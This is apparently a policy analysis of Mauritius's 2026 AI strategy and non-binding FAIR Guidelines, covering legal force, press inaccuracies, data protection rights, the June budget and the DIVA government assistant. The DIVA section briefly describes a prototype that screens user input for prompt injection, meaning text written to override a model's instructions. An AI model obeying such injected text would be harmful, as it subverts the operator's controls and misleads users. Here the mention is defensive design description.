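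For now, an employer has to choose the tier for its own screener, and the medium tier's cheaper controls give it a reason to choose that one. At the August congress, Ramtohul invited human resources professionals to write their own company rules on AI, allAfrica reported. A competent authority could settle many of the doubtful cases with a few simple criteria. For example, it could treat as high risk any screener that rejects applications nobody has read, and any loan-scoring tool that handles more than a certain number of applications a year.

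## Whether the FAIR Guidelines bind anyone

The FAIR Guidelines are not legally binding. In them, the Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation describes a "shared, non-binding approach" and writes that the Guidelines "do not create legal obligations". An employer would therefore break no law by putting a risky job-application screener in the medium tier. Some press coverage of the launch gave the opposite impression. TechCabal, for example, wrote in its headline that the new policy made ethics "mandatory, not optional".

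TechCabal's article calls the Guidelines "currently non-binding" and says nobody faces fines for ignoring them, but later describes them as "a baseline requirement, not optional guidance". These descriptions conflict, and the official text supports only the first.

Some official wording makes the Guidelines sound binding. The strategy refers to using them for "enforcing ethical safeguards" in its planned sandboxes, and calls its governance framework "the floor, not the ceiling". The Guidelines describe their expectations as "ongoing obligations" and call for responsibility for AI systems to be "enforceable". A regulator could enforce the FAIR values in a sandbox by making them a condition of entry and removing firms that broke them. Outside a sandbox, an organisation can ignore these values unless a law, a contract or a regulator's rule requires it to follow them.

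### Three claims in the press

TechCabal also reported that AI systems in fintech and gaming must undergo bias audits, that foreign providers must appoint local representatives, and that the government is offering tax credits to encourage adoption. Neither the strategy nor the Guidelines contains any of these measures, but each resembles something in another document.

#### Bias audits

The strategy asks organisations to look for bias and reduce it, and the ministry expects more testing as risk rises. Neither document requires an audit or mentions betting and gaming. The risk tiers do not single out the betting and gaming industry, so a betting company's email sorter would be low risk.

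The gaming part of the claim may come from the trade press. Focus Gaming News predicted that the Guidelines would influence how betting companies use AI to monitor players, detect fraud and personalise marketing, and iAfrica made a similar prediction. Neither reported compulsory audits. The fintech part resembles guidance that FSC Mauritius issued in September 2025. That guidance recommends "regular audits" to find and correct bias in AI models, but this is one of nine principles that the regulator calls non-binding.

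#### Local representatives

*The Data Protection Act 2017* requires some foreign organisations to nominate a representative established in Mauritius. The duty applies to an organisation based abroad if it uses equipment in Mauritius to process personal data, except where the data only passes through the country. It doesn't depend on whether the organisation uses AI, so it could apply to a foreign payroll company that has a server in Mauritius and uses no AI, and might not apply to a foreign AI company that runs its model entirely on servers abroad.

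Kwet Ng wants a broader duty in the AI law he proposes. In an interview published on 13 April, within days of the launch, he told Sivaramen that foreign AI providers should have to name a person or company in Mauritius that is responsible for compliance. A Mauritian regulator could then act against that representative instead of pursuing a developer in another country. The duty he described is close to the one TechCabal described, but it remains a private proposal.

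#### Tax credits

The third claim probably comes from the 2018 AI strategy, which, according to The Commonwealth, recommended tax credits, matching grants and other incentives for AI. The only tax benefits in the 2026 strategy are meant to attract foreign experts.

TechCabal says the planned AI council would have public, private and international members, and would oversee projects and measure their social and economic effects. Digital Watch describes the council proposed in 2018 in almost the same terms, whereas the 2026 strategy does not specify the new council's membership. TechCabal therefore probably confused the two strategies.

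Companies can claim a tax deduction for AI spending under the Finance Act 2025. Since 2026, those with annual turnover of up to 100 million rupees (about $2.2 million) have been able to deduct twice what they spend on AI, according to the *Investment Policy Monitor* of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Unlike a credit, which reduces the tax bill itself, a deduction reduces the profit on which a company pays tax. At a tax rate of 15%, for example, a company that spent 100,000 rupees on AI would deduct 200,000 rupees and save 30,000 rupees in tax. As far as UNCTAD's summary shows, companies do not have to follow the FAIR Guidelines to qualify.

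### How the Guidelines could gain force

The ministry intends some of the Guidelines to become binding later. It distinguishes "foundational principles" from mechanisms that depend on context, and lets policymakers decide how formal each should become. Parliament might, for instance, require every organisation to name someone responsible for each high-risk system, and let sector regulators choose the tests.

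There are five main routes by which the Guidelines could gain force:

| Route | How it would work | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing contracts | A buyer includes FAIR terms in a contract, and the supplier has to keep to them | Buyers can already do this; the strategy promises purchasing guidelines that cover ethics |
| Administrative instructions | The government orders its own staff to follow parts of the Guidelines | The ministry lists this as an option, but neither document contains an instruction |
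| Sector regulators' rules | A regulator turns FAIR values into rules or checks them during inspections | Finance has non-binding guidance on AI and older binding rules on automated advice |
| Court judgments | A judge uses the Guidelines to help decide whether an organisation took proper care | The ministry says courts can rely on the Guidelines, but Mauritius has no AI statute that tells them to |
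| Legislation | Parliament creates duties, penalties and remedies | No AI bill appears to have reached Parliament; in July the minister spoke of defining a law by 2027 |

Contracts are the quickest of these routes because they need no new law. For example, a public hospital buying a diagnostic tool could require the vendor to report serious faults within two days. If the vendor hid a fault for a month, the hospital could claim damages or end the contract, depending on its terms. But a patient misdiagnosed by the tool might be unable to enforce the contract because they are not a party to it. The hospital may also choose not to enforce it, to avoid a dispute with a supplier it needs.

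The government could issue a single administrative instruction requiring every ministry to keep a written risk assessment for each medium- or high-risk system, and treat failure to do so as a disciplinary matter. Private companies would be unaffected unless they sold to the state. This is perhaps the easiest way for the government to show that it takes the Guidelines seriously, because it controls the staff and the ministry already expects public bodies to "lead by example".

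Courts could give the Guidelines weight without making them law. If an applicant sued a lender over a faulty credit-scoring tool, the judge might ask what a careful lender would have done. The Guidelines recommend testing before launch, so a lender that had skipped testing would have to explain why. The judge could still decide that the recommendation was unsuitable or that the missing test made no difference. This route is slow because someone has to suffer harm, discover that AI was involved and pay for a case before a court can consider the Guidelines.

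The ministry reserves legislation for cases "justified by risk, scale or societal impact" and leaves enforcement powers and legal remedies to Parliament. Parts of the Guidelines would therefore probably remain advice even if Parliament passed legislation.

### What sector regulators have issued

Finance is ahead of other sectors. FSC Mauritius' *FSC issues Guidance Notes on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) announced guidance for insurers, wealth managers and other financial firms outside banking. The guidance took effect on 19 September 2025, almost seven months before the FAIR launch, and the regulator "urged" licensed firms to adopt it.

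The nine principles cover fairness, transparency, accountability, privacy, security, environmental sustainability, human-centricity, continuous monitoring, and compliance and ethics. Some of the advice is more concrete than the FAIR Guidelines. FSC Mauritius recommends a clear channel for customers to ask about AI-based services and a complaints system for decisions made with AI. It also suggests a matrix showing who is responsible for a system at each stage, with a formal handover when responsibility passes between teams. A data scientist might be responsible for an insurer's pricing model at launch, and the sales department a year later. Without a handover, each could assume the other was watching for errors.

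Licensed firms must follow some of this guidance whether or not they adopt it, because its privacy principle repeats duties from the Data Protection Act. The regulator also states that the guidance does not limit its statutory powers. An insurer would not face a penalty merely for having no responsibility matrix, but the regulator could act if the resulting confusion led the insurer to break an existing rule.

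Firms that use AI to give financial advice already face binding rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a licensing system for services that give advice through computer programs or AI with little human involvement. The rules cover governance, algorithm testing, disclosures to clients, checks that advice suits the client, record-keeping and independent evaluation of the software. They date from 2021, according to the title in FSC Mauritius' references. They are the closest thing in Mauritian finance to the compulsory audits that TechCabal reported, but they cover only one type of service, and an independent evaluation of software need not include a bias test.

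These rules also use an outdated definition of AI, as "algorithms designed by individuals" that choose the best action according to parameters set in advance. Modern systems learn much of their behaviour from data, so a firm could argue that no individual designed the part that gives the advice. Ramtohul criticised this kind of definition in his April speech. An outdated definition matters more in binding rules than in non-binding guidelines, because it could decide whether a firm needs a licence.

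The Higher Education Commission has issued guidelines for universities that, according to the Republic of Mauritius, emphasise transparency, fairness, accountability, inclusivity, non-discrimination, privacy and security. A university could apply these values to software that marks essays or detects cheating, and a false accusation of cheating could end a student's degree. The government drew on the guidelines for the strategy's ethical pillars but does not describe them as creating legal duties.

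The strategy describes no existing AI rules from the Bank of Mauritius. FSC Mauritius aims its guidance at firms outside banking, so a borrower's protection may depend on whether the lender is a bank. The ministry asks regulators to coordinate and avoid conflicting requirements, but the Guidelines give it no power to make them do so.

### Automated decisions in data protection law

The Data Protection Act already gives people rights that the Guidelines only recommend. It binds the state as well as private organisations. Section 38 covers automated decisions about individuals, and Global CBPR Forum describes it as a right not to be subject to them. According to FSC Mauritius, the section applies to decisions with legal effects or similarly significant consequences. Firms that make such decisions must:

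- tell people that automated decision-making is taking place;
- give meaningful information about its logic, criteria and significance;
- let people ask for a human to intervene, express their views and contest the outcome.

Under section 34, an organisation must also assess privacy risks before it introduces a system likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Mauritius* lists automated decision-making among the things an organisation must explain when it collects personal data. An applicant should therefore learn about automated decision-making when they apply, not only after a refusal.

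Suppose an online lender uses software to refuse a loan without human involvement. The applicant can ask the lender how the software decided and request a human review. If the lender refuses these requests, the applicant can complain to the Data Protection Commissioner. *The Data Protection Act 2017* requires the commissioner to investigate unless the complaint is frivolous or vexatious, and allows the commissioner to order the lender to produce documents. The commissioner can then issue an enforcement notice that gives the lender at least 21 days to correct the problem. Ignoring the notice without a reasonable excuse is an offence, with a fine of up to 50,000 rupees and up to two years in prison.

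For automated decisions that use personal data, Mauritius already has an enforcer, an investigation procedure and a penalty, but the FAIR Guidelines have nothing comparable. The data protection commissioner's office is independent by law, and its officers can search premises with a magistrate's warrant. A person who disagrees with the commissioner's decision can appeal.

#### Gaps in the protection

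The Act gives people less protection when a human takes part in the decision. If a loan officer approves every recommendation the software makes, the lender could argue that section 38 does not apply because the officer made the decisions. The ministry expects oversight to be "meaningful rather than symbolic", and a court or the commissioner could use that standard to decide whether the officer had exercised judgement. The Guidelines could then strengthen an existing right without becoming law.

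The duty to explain is also vague, and Ng told Sivaramen that this makes the section almost impossible to enforce. A lender might answer that its software "considered your financial profile", which doesn't explain the refusal. But the Act lets the commissioner issue codes of practice and guidelines. Without a new AI law, a code could require lenders to state the main factors behind a refusal and what the applicant could change, which is close to what Ng wants.

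Another gap is that the Act does not apply to exchanges of information between ministries and other public bodies that require the information on a need-to-know basis. This matters more as services become connected. The strategy describes a Citizen Data Hub, meant to hold a single authoritative record for the whole population and supply it to government services. If a mistake in that record spread between ministries and led to a wrong decision on benefits, the person affected could find it difficult to challenge the exchange itself, even if the final decision fell under the Act.

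The fine of 50,000 rupees is small for a large company. It is about $1,100 at the exchange rate in UNCTAD's summary, probably less than a thorough bias test costs. The possible prison term is a stronger deterrent, but a court may hesitate to jail a manager over a poor explanation. The Act's provisions on complaints and enforcement notices also do not provide for compensation. The commissioner could make a lender correct its procedures, but an applicant who lost a house purchase would still have to sue for the loss.

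### Binding rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act contrasts most clearly with the FAIR Guidelines because it is already law. Ng told Sivaramen in April 2026 that the Act's bans on the most dangerous uses were in force and that its duties for high-risk systems would follow in stages. Both the European and Mauritian tiers run from minor to unacceptable risks, but only the European tiers carry legal duties.

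South Africa and Kenya were considering stronger rules than Mauritius when the FAIR Guidelines appeared. TechCabal reported in April 2026 that South Africa's draft national AI policy proposed fines of about $530,000 or up to ten years in prison for serious ethical breaches. Kenya was planning a strong AI regulator, which TechCabal called a "powerful AI sheriff". Companies did not yet face the South African penalties, and in April the two countries differed from Mauritius mostly in what they intended to do. Unlike all three, the European Union already had a comprehensive AI law in operation.

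### The case for starting with non-binding rules

Mauritius can issue guidelines without first building an institution to enforce them. A regulator would add costs. Ng, who proposes one, wants it to pay technical staff more than normal civil-service salaries so that it doesn't lose them to private companies. He would fund it from the state budget, registration fees, charges for using sandboxes and, at first, international aid.

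Guidelines are also easier to change than legislation because the ministry can revise them without returning to Parliament. It plans to do so when technology, evidence or foreign rules change. Ng accepts that legislation can fall behind, and said that autonomous agents were already posing problems for parts of the European law written with earlier systems in mind. He proposes putting lists of high-risk and banned uses in annexes that officials could review every two years, and letting some provisions expire unless Parliament renews them. That would reduce the problem, but the core duties and definitions would still need to be right from the start.

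Small companies would benefit most from light regulation. Ng said Mauritius has about 975 companies in technology and outsourced business services, most of them small, and that the full European requirements would be far too expensive for a start-up with five employees. He would give small firms more time, simpler forms and lower fees. The Ministry of Information Technology, Communication and Innovation also wants proportionate treatment for them. Voluntary rules achieve this without requiring officials to decide who qualifies for an exemption.

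The guidelines could attract investors or deter them. TechCabal argues that Mauritius cannot compete with larger African economies on size and is instead offering trust, as a "boutique" AI regulator. Flexible rules might attract a company that wants to test a product quickly. But an investor who wants to know what happens if the product harms someone will learn little from guidelines that create no liability. Ng argues that investment funds mark down countries without clear AI rules. He gives no figures, and it is unclear whether AI law matters as much to investors as taxes, talent and market size.

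A binding law would be hardest to enforce against large foreign companies. Ng thinks they would accept reasonable rules, because they adapted to European privacy law instead of leaving Europe. The comparison is weak because Mauritius is a tiny market, and a company would lose little by withholding a product from it. Ng concedes that Mauritius could not directly regulate companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta through domestic law alone. He would require local organisations to assess the risks when they use these companies' models, and would accept safety assessments already carried out in Europe. The Guidelines also make the deploying organisation responsible, so the two approaches differ less in how they treat foreign models than in what happens to a local organisation that fails to act.

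### The case against

Without penalties, careful organisations may pay for safeguards that their competitors skip. Suppose two lenders buy the same credit-scoring tool, and one spends 400,000 rupees on testing it for bias. If the test shows that the tool wrongly rejects rural applicants, that lender must also pay to correct it. The other lender avoids these costs and can offer slightly cheaper loans. Customers cannot see which lender tested its tool, so they will not necessarily favour the one that did. A binding duty to test would make both lenders pay for testing.

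This argument is weaker where organisations have other reasons to take care. A financial firm must satisfy its supervisor, a supplier may want to keep a government contract, and a company with European clients may have to meet European rules. The argument is stronger in areas like recruitment by local companies, where there may be no such pressure.

The Guidelines also name no enforcer. The ministry asks regulators to apply the FAIR values but does not change their legal powers. If a landlord's software rejected tenants because of where they grew up, several bodies might have some connection to the case, but possibly none could order a change. The Data Protection Commissioner could examine the use of personal data, but not necessarily whether the result was fair. TechCabal states that AI systems must not discriminate by income, gender, ethnicity or geography, but the Guidelines contain no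 such list. They refer only to "prohibited grounds", so the rejected tenants would have to find protection in another law.

People harmed by AI have the strongest case for binding rules. The ministry says that ways to review and challenge decisions "should be available", but a person cannot use that statement to force an organisation to provide them. Ng proposes a right to human review of high-impact decisions, a complaints process in Kreol as well as English and French, legal aid, and group claims by people harmed by the same system. Group claims would be particularly useful when an error costs each person too little to justify a separate case. If faulty software overcharged 3,000 customers by 2,000 rupees each, hardly any would sue alone, although their losses would total six million rupees.

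A short law could cover only high-risk uses of AI, requiring organisations to disclose them, offer human review and answer to a named regulator. The Guidelines would still cover tools such as grammar checkers and scheduling software. Such a law would be compatible with the strategy, in which the government rejected only an immediate and rigid AI act, and it would need fewer specialists than the full European model. The government would still have to define "high risk" more precisely than the present tiers do.

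Ng's measure of success is whether an elderly woman in the town of Mahébourg can find out why an algorithm rejected her application for benefits, challenge the decision and get a fair hearing. If software made the decision alone, the Data Protection Act gives her a basis for asking. If an official signed whatever the software recommended, she might first have to prove that the official did not meaningfully review the application, using records that only the ministry holds. The FAIR Guidelines recommend that the ministry keep those records and explain the decision to her, but they do not give her a right to either.

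## Putting the strategy into practice, May to December 2026

By late May 2026, the ministry's AI Unit had put the strategy, the FAIR Guidelines and a small prototype of DIVA, the planned virtual assistant, online. The first new money came on 19 June, when Navin Ramgoolam, the prime minister and finance minister, presented the 2026–27 budget.

### The June budget

Ramgoolam made AI and digitisation the first of the budget's seven pillars. He wants 50,000 Mauritians, nearly 4% of the population, "enabled or trained in practical AI use" within a year. Menon Seeboo (2026), in *A future-ready Mauritius*, gives the breakdown:

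| Group | Number | What they would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary school teachers | 8,000 | Training, and an AI tool for preparing lessons, assessing pupils and giving feedback |
| Grade 9 pupils | 12,000 | AI learning tools |
| Developers, entrepreneurs, professionals and other workers | 25,000 | Training in practical AI skills |
| Public officers | 5,000 | Training to use AI safely and responsibly |

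The pupils would get tools rather than a course, so the training target is effectively 38,000. Neither Menon Seeboo nor *Budget Highlights 2026/2027* (2026), a summary by the Mauritius Chamber of Commerce and Industry (MCCI), mentions a minimum course length or a final test. Officials could therefore count a one-hour webinar the same as a month of classes.

In early August, Ramtohul announced a forthcoming programme to train 15,000 civil servants, students, professionals and teachers, according to allAfrica's *Avinash Ramtohul appelle à une adoption «responsable» de l'IA* (2026). Three weeks later, he repeated the earlier figure of 50,000 to Mauritius Times. The smaller number may be a first phase or a separate programme. If the training started in September, the government would have to reach about 5,000 people a month to meet the larger target by the end of June 2027.

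The government set aside 25 million rupees (about $550,000) for a National AI Learning Platform with courses, certificates and a programme for start-ups. That is 500 rupees (about $11) each for 50,000 people, which could pay for online lessons but not much classroom teaching, although the teachers' tool may have separate funding.

Some of the other measures closely match parts of the strategy. Ramgoolam promised a National Artificial Intelligence Guideline for universities and the civil service, and a network of "AI champions" developed with the Indian government. The health service would get a unit to evaluate AI and other new technologies and introduce them safely. The unit would partly fill a gap in the strategy, which names no regulator for AI in hospitals. A new special economic zone at Côte d'Or would have a scheme to attract AI businesses, and start-ups would pay no income tax for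 ten years.

The government also extended a tax credit for manufacturers to June 2029. MCCI lists AI as eligible spending, along with machinery and patents. A manufacturer that spent one million rupees on an AI system could take 150,000 rupees off its tax bill in each of three years. The credit was already in force when the strategy was launched, so it is another possible source of TechCabal's report that Mauritius was offering tax credits for AI.

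Other plans in the budget carry more risk. The Financial Intelligence Unit would use AI to detect suspicious transactions, and the police would expand Safe City, their camera network. The FAIR Guidelines place "mass surveillance" in the unacceptable tier. A camera network does not necessarily count as mass surveillance, but the government decided to expand Safe City before naming anyone to judge what does, and neither summary of the budget mentions a FAIR risk assessment.

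The press disagreed about how much had changed. allAfrica's *Le pari de Navin Ramgoolam sur la prochaine révolution technologique* (2026), an article from the newspaper L'Express, called the 2026-27 budget the first to treat AI as a pillar of economic growth instead of a tool for modernising the administration. This is somewhat overstated, because EDB Mauritius had described AI in the previous budget as a catalyst for transforming the economy. The headline of Le Defi Media Group's *Budget 2026-2027* called AI a pillar whose strategy was "encore à préciser" (still to be specified). Dookhony warned in *Mauritius Budget 2026-27* that the margin for error was "essentially zero" and that success would depend on execution.

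### A separate strategy for finance

On 25 June the government launched a National Fintech Strategy for 2026–2030, written with technical help from the UN Economic Commission for Africa. allAfrica's *Focus sur l'IA, la cybersécurité et l'inclusion dans la nouvelle stratégie* (2026) lists its six themes:

- stronger regulation;
- innovation;
- digital infrastructure and cybersecurity;
- skills;
- investment and international cooperation;
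- financial inclusion and consumer protection.

The plans include an AI learning platform, a national framework of fintech skills and support for start-ups. At the launch, Jyoti Jeetun, the minister for financial services, called for AI legislation based on responsibility, fairness and inclusion, which are close to the FAIR values. Ramtohul said a week later that he was consulting on an AI law, so by July two ministers publicly supported legislation.

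A National Fintech Governance Committee will coordinate the work. MCCI lists the committee's creation among the changes to the Financial Services Act, which suggests it will have a legal basis. The National AI Strategy gives no legal basis for its own coordinating body, the National AI Council.

The Financial Services Commission and the Bank of Mauritius signed a cooperation agreement at the launch. allAfrica does not report its terms, but cooperation could help borrowers, whose protection against faulty AI may now depend on whether their lender is a bank. In the budget, the government also announced an open banking framework that would let banks and authorised fintech companies share customers' financial data. Lenders would then have more data to feed into credit-scoring tools, so the need for cooperation will probably grow.

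### Deepfakes and impersonation

In early July the MP Manoj Seeburn asked Ramtohul what safeguards the government planned against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), disinformation, invasions of privacy and impersonation. allAfrica's *Avinash Ramtohul souligne l'importance de protéger les droits des citoyens* (2026) reports that he cited the strategy, the FAIR principles, public awareness campaigns, compliance training for staff and Indian expertise. He added that the principles were consistent with African Union and regional frameworks. Rodrigues, the republic's second-largest island, would get its own computer emergency team and a unit to coordinate AI.

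Most of this answer does not address Seeburn's question. The FAIR Guidelines are for organisations that build or use AI openly. A person who clones a politician's voice to spread a false story, or a relative's voice to ask for money, has no reason to follow them. Victims need someone to remove the material quickly, and the police need a way to find out who made it.

In August, Ramtohul said the government was negotiating an agreement with online platforms on removing harmful content and revising the law on cybersecurity and cybercrime. He estimated that the platforms earn about two billion rupees (roughly $44 million) a year from the Mauritian market and argued that this gives them a greater responsibility to users, allAfrica reported.

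An agreement could work faster than a prosecution, particularly if it required platforms to remove fake intimate images within a set number of hours. It could also lead platforms to take down legitimate criticism, which is a sensitive issue in Mauritius, where the regulator ordered social media suspended just before the 2024 election. The agreement would need a narrow definition of harmful content and a way for people to contest a removal.

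### The AI Innovation Lab and KOREK!

By the end of August the ministry had opened an AI Innovation Lab. Ramtohul told Mauritius Times that the lab has a training room with 24 computers and an electronics laboratory for robotics, sensors and circuit design. It is open to entrepreneurs, researchers, and secondary school and university students. The lab resembles the Fab Labs in the strategy and is one of the few parts of the plan that people can already visit.

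The lab's capacity is small compared with the training target. If the ministry filled all 24 seats with a new group every two working days, the lab could train about 3,000 people in a year of 250 working days. Online courses, schools and employers would have to reach almost everyone else. The lab would probably do more good by training teachers, who could pass on what they learned, and by giving access to equipment that people cannot use online.

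KOREK!, the government's app for public services, has also grown. Ramtohul said it began with a service for drivers' penalty points. The government then added driving licence details, information from the Central Electricity Board and an AI-assisted way to report water leaks. In late August it added applications for an estimate of the State Age Pension, which replaces the basic retirement pension on 1 January 2027.

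Ramtohul mentioned AI only in connection with the leak reports, so KOREK! is so far mainly a conventional digital service. Putting services online first is sensible, because an assistant can do little for citizens until the services behind it are available. Leak reporting is also a fairly safe use of AI, since a misclassified report may delay a repair crew but doesn't deprive anyone of a right.

Ramtohul's measure of success is easier and faster dealings with the state, and the water service could show whether that measure is practical. The government could compare the time from report to repair for leaks reported through the app with the time for those reported by telephone. This would show whether people get a better service, while the number of leak reports would show only that they use the app.

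### The business survey

In mid-2026, the Mauritius Qualifications Authority, the Chamber of Commerce and Industry, and the trade association for outsourcing and telecommunications companies launched an AI Adoption, Readiness and Governance Survey of Mauritian businesses. According to ITWeb Africa's *Mauritius launches AI readiness survey*, the organisers want to find out how widely local companies use AI, how ready they are to adopt it, and how they govern it. They expect the findings to inform policy. The article reports no results and gives no date for them.

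*Mauritius Launches Business AI Adoption and Governance Survey* (Whitehead, 2026) presents the survey as a way to measure progress against the national strategy, though it can do this only in part. The strategy has no numerical targets for business, and the organisers began the survey after the strategy's launch, so the first results will be a baseline. The survey also covers companies but not ministries, although most of the strategy's proposed uses of AI are in government.

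The survey results may make businesses look better than they are, because companies that already use AI are more likely to respond and few managers will volunteer that nobody checks their systems. Specific questions would help. "How many of your AI systems have a written risk assessment?" is harder to answer with a vague assurance than "Do you use AI responsibly?" If the organisers asked about the records that the FAIR Guidelines recommend, they could provide the first evidence of whether anyone follows the guidelines.

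### What is still missing

The strategy and the Guidelines rely on several documents and bodies that the government had not yet produced at the launch. The signs since then suggest that most are still missing:

| Item | Purpose | Latest sign |
|---|---|---|
| AI Playbook | Practical tools for applying the Guidelines | Not on the AI Unit's list of public documents in late May |
| National AI Council | Coordinating ministries and sector regulators | Not among the steps Ramtohul described to Mauritius Times in August |
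| Purchasing guidelines | Ethical terms for buying AI | Not among the changes to public purchasing in MCCI's budget summary |
| National Artificial Intelligence Guideline | Rules for universities and the civil service | Promised in the June budget |

A ministry can finish a document without publishing it, so none of this proves that the documents are unfinished. The "Mauritius AI Council" in the OECD catalogue is the older Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council, not the new body.

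The missing purchasing guidelines are the most urgent, because public bodies are already planning to buy AI. In the budget, the government announced a multilingual chatbot for its business-licensing platform and a similar tool for the Financial Services Commission, in addition to DIVA. Without common terms, each buyer has to negotiate separately on testing, updates and access to records. The government revised its purchasing rules in June, but the changes MCCI lists concern local production, price adjustments and hiring experts from the diaspora.

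The National Artificial Intelligence Guideline could matter more than its small place in the budget suggests. If the government issued it as an instruction to civil servants, part of the FAIR approach would become binding inside the state without a new law. The guideline could also add to the confusion. Universities already have the FAIR Guidelines and separate guidance from the Higher Education Commission, so a third document would need to make clear which one they should follow.

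### DIVA as a test of the Guidelines

DIVA is the government's most ambitious plan for AI in public services. The National AI Strategy calls it the "default channel to interact with citizens" and a round-the-clock companion for every Mauritian who uses a government mobile service. Ramtohul was more cautious in August, telling Mauritius Times that DIVA would "progressively" become such an interface.

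DIVA may not be the government's first assistant. *Revolutionary Implementation for the Government of Mauritius*, by the technology company Talkk.AI, describes building MAIA, the Mauritius AI Assistant, to streamline services and change how citizens deal with the state. The supplier's own description is weak evidence of how well MAIA worked. Records of the questions MAIA failed to answer would help whoever builds DIVA.

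#### How the prototype works

The government is buying the official DIVA through its Digital Service Assistant project. The AI Unit's prototype only answers questions about the Blueprint, the strategy and the Guidelines. According to the Mauritius AI Unit, a question goes through these steps:

1. The user types the question into a web page.
2. The page sends it to a small program on Cloudflare's network. The program limits how many questions a user can send and looks for suspicious input, including prompt injection, in which someone writes text to override the system's instructions.
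3. The program forwards the question to an Anthropic model. The model also receives the unit's instructions, which contain text from the three documents and tell it to answer only from them.
4. The model writes an answer, and the page displays it.

The program also holds the key to the Anthropic account, so users cannot copy the key and run up charges. The AI Unit says there are eight layers of security but names only six.

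The prototype gives the model the document text with every question instead of searching a database, so the model cannot miss a passage because a search failed to find it. This is practical for three documents, but probably too slow and expensive for the rules, forms and notices of every ministry. The official DIVA would need to find the relevant passages first and give only those to the model.

Instructing the model to answer only from the documents makes invented answers less likely, but it can still misread a passage or combine two that do not belong together. Errors in the source text can also lead to wrong answers. The unit's machine-readable copy of the Guidelines has paragraphs out of order, so if the prototype used that copy, it could answer a question about mass surveillance incorrectly even if the model followed its instructions.

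The prototype can show officials and the public how such a system works, but not whether DIVA will be safe, because it does not handle personal records, identify users or submit applications.

#### Which risk tier DIVA belongs in

Any one of the Guidelines' escalation triggers calls for closer control, and DIVA would meet several even in its simplest form:

| What DIVA does | Example | Triggers |
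|---|---|---|
| Answers general questions | Explains who can claim a pension | Many users, access to essential services, little human oversight |
| Reads a user's records | Tells a user what pension to expect | The same three, plus sensitive data |
| Acts for a user | Completes and submits the pension claim | The same four, plus greater autonomy |

If the government began with general questions and later gave DIVA access to personal records, the change of purpose would be a further trigger.

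The main reason to treat DIVA as high risk is that it is meant to be the "default" route to public services, so its mistakes would affect whether people get what the law entitles them to. The Guidelines would allow light controls for an optional chatbot that gives out office hours. If 200,000 people each asked DIVA one question a month and it answered 99% correctly, it would give 2,000 wrong answers a month.

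Many of those mistakes would be hard to find. For example, a widow might ask DIVA whether she can claim a benefit, receive a wrong "no" and not apply. The ministry would not have refused her, so it would send no letter and she would have nothing to appeal. The Data Protection Act's right to challenge an automated decision may not help either, because DIVA gave her information and did not decide a claim. The benefits office's figures would not show the problem, since they cover only people who applied.

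To catch such errors, the government would have to check a random sample of conversations against the official rules. It should also report accuracy separately for Kreol, French and English. If DIVA got 1% of answers wrong in English and 7% in Kreol, an average of 4% would hide the poorer service for Kreol speakers. When asked about eligibility, DIVA could quote the rule, link to its source and offer a conversation with an official, instead of answering just yes or no. The government would need to keep telephone lines and counters open for people who cannot or do not want to use the app.

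#### What a citizen can see

A citizen can read the strategy, the Guidelines, the Blueprint and the description of the prototype on the Mauritius AI Unit page. For the official DIVA, the page gives only the name of the purchasing project. It does not link to:

- the tender, the contract or the name of the supplier;
- a risk assessment or the chosen risk tier;
- test results;
- rules on which personal records DIVA may read;
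- the name of the official responsible.

Some of these may not exist yet, and purchasing notices may appear on other government websites. The government has good reasons to keep some details private, such as security weaknesses or a bidder's prices, but those reasons do not apply to the risk tier or to a summary of the tests. Until Mauritius has the Freedom of Information Act that the Blueprint proposed, citizens will depend largely on what the ministry chooses to publish.

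### Computing power and access

Ramtohul told Mauritius Times that the main obstacles were differing systems and laws across government institutions, poor data standards, and a lack of skills. "We cannot purchase our way into becoming an AI nation," he said. Equipment still matters, and much of the new equipment will come from Mauritius Telecom, not the ministry.

Veemal Gungadin, the company's chief executive, told Mauritius Times in July that it would invest 20 billion rupees (about $440 million) between 2026 and 2029. The money also covers internet connections, submarine cables and data centres, so only part of it is for AI. The company is adding GPU clusters and has turned its cloud platform into what Gungadin calls a sovereign cloud, which keeps data under Mauritian jurisdiction.

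These investments overlap with the shared computing facility in the strategy but do not replace it. The government named neither a budget for the facility nor anyone to run it. It promised universities and small firms GPU time and credits, whereas Mauritius Telecom has to earn a return. The government could buy GPU time from the company and pass it on to them, but it would have to budget for that.

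Mauritius Telecom also has an interest in the education plans. It piloted its mytGPT Education assistant in ten schools, and Ramgoolam cited the pilot's success when he promised an AI tool to all 8,000 secondary teachers. Menon Seeboo does not report who will supply that tool. Buying it would be a good early chance to apply the FAIR vendor checks, especially because teachers would use it to help assess children.

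Gungadin also announced airegistry.mu, a public list of AI models and agents suited to Mauritius. It helps users find products, and each provider remains responsible for its own. The strategy also plans registers of models and datasets, but those are for the government's work on AI governance. A listing on airegistry.mu therefore does not show that anyone has checked a product against the Guidelines.

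In September, an opinion article in Le Mauricien, *Mauritius Doesn’t Need to Build Fable. It Needs an AI Pass*, compared two fictional students. One has paid subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, while the other uses free versions on a school computer shared with ten classmates. The writer argues that internet access in schools, which 93% of secondary schools had in 2025, is no longer enough, and suggests special prices for developing countries.

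Access would be expensive at the prices the article gives. Anthropic's Fable model costs $10 for every million tokens (pieces of words) that a user sends and $50 for every million the model produces. A pupil who sent one million tokens and received 200,000 each month would cost $20 a month. For the 12,000 Grade 9 pupils in the budget, the total would be about $2.9 million a year, or roughly 130 million rupees, five times the budget of the national learning platform. Cheaper models would cut the bill sharply and are good enough for much schoolwork, but a pass that offered only weaker models would leave some of the gap between the two students.

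### Who may let AI decide

In his September article in Mauritius Times, Gleb Tsipursky argued that Mauritius needs a "decision-rights map" before it expands its use of AI. Organisations would sort their tasks by how much authority AI has over each. Without one, he wrote, some employees trust polished output too readily, while others check everything so thoroughly that AI saves them no time.

The map would suit DIVA well. DIVA could give out office hours with routine monitoring and fill in a form for the user to approve. An official could check a pension estimate before the user relied on it, and only an official could refuse a claim. Ministers could then expand DIVA one task at a time instead of deciding whether the whole assistant is safe.

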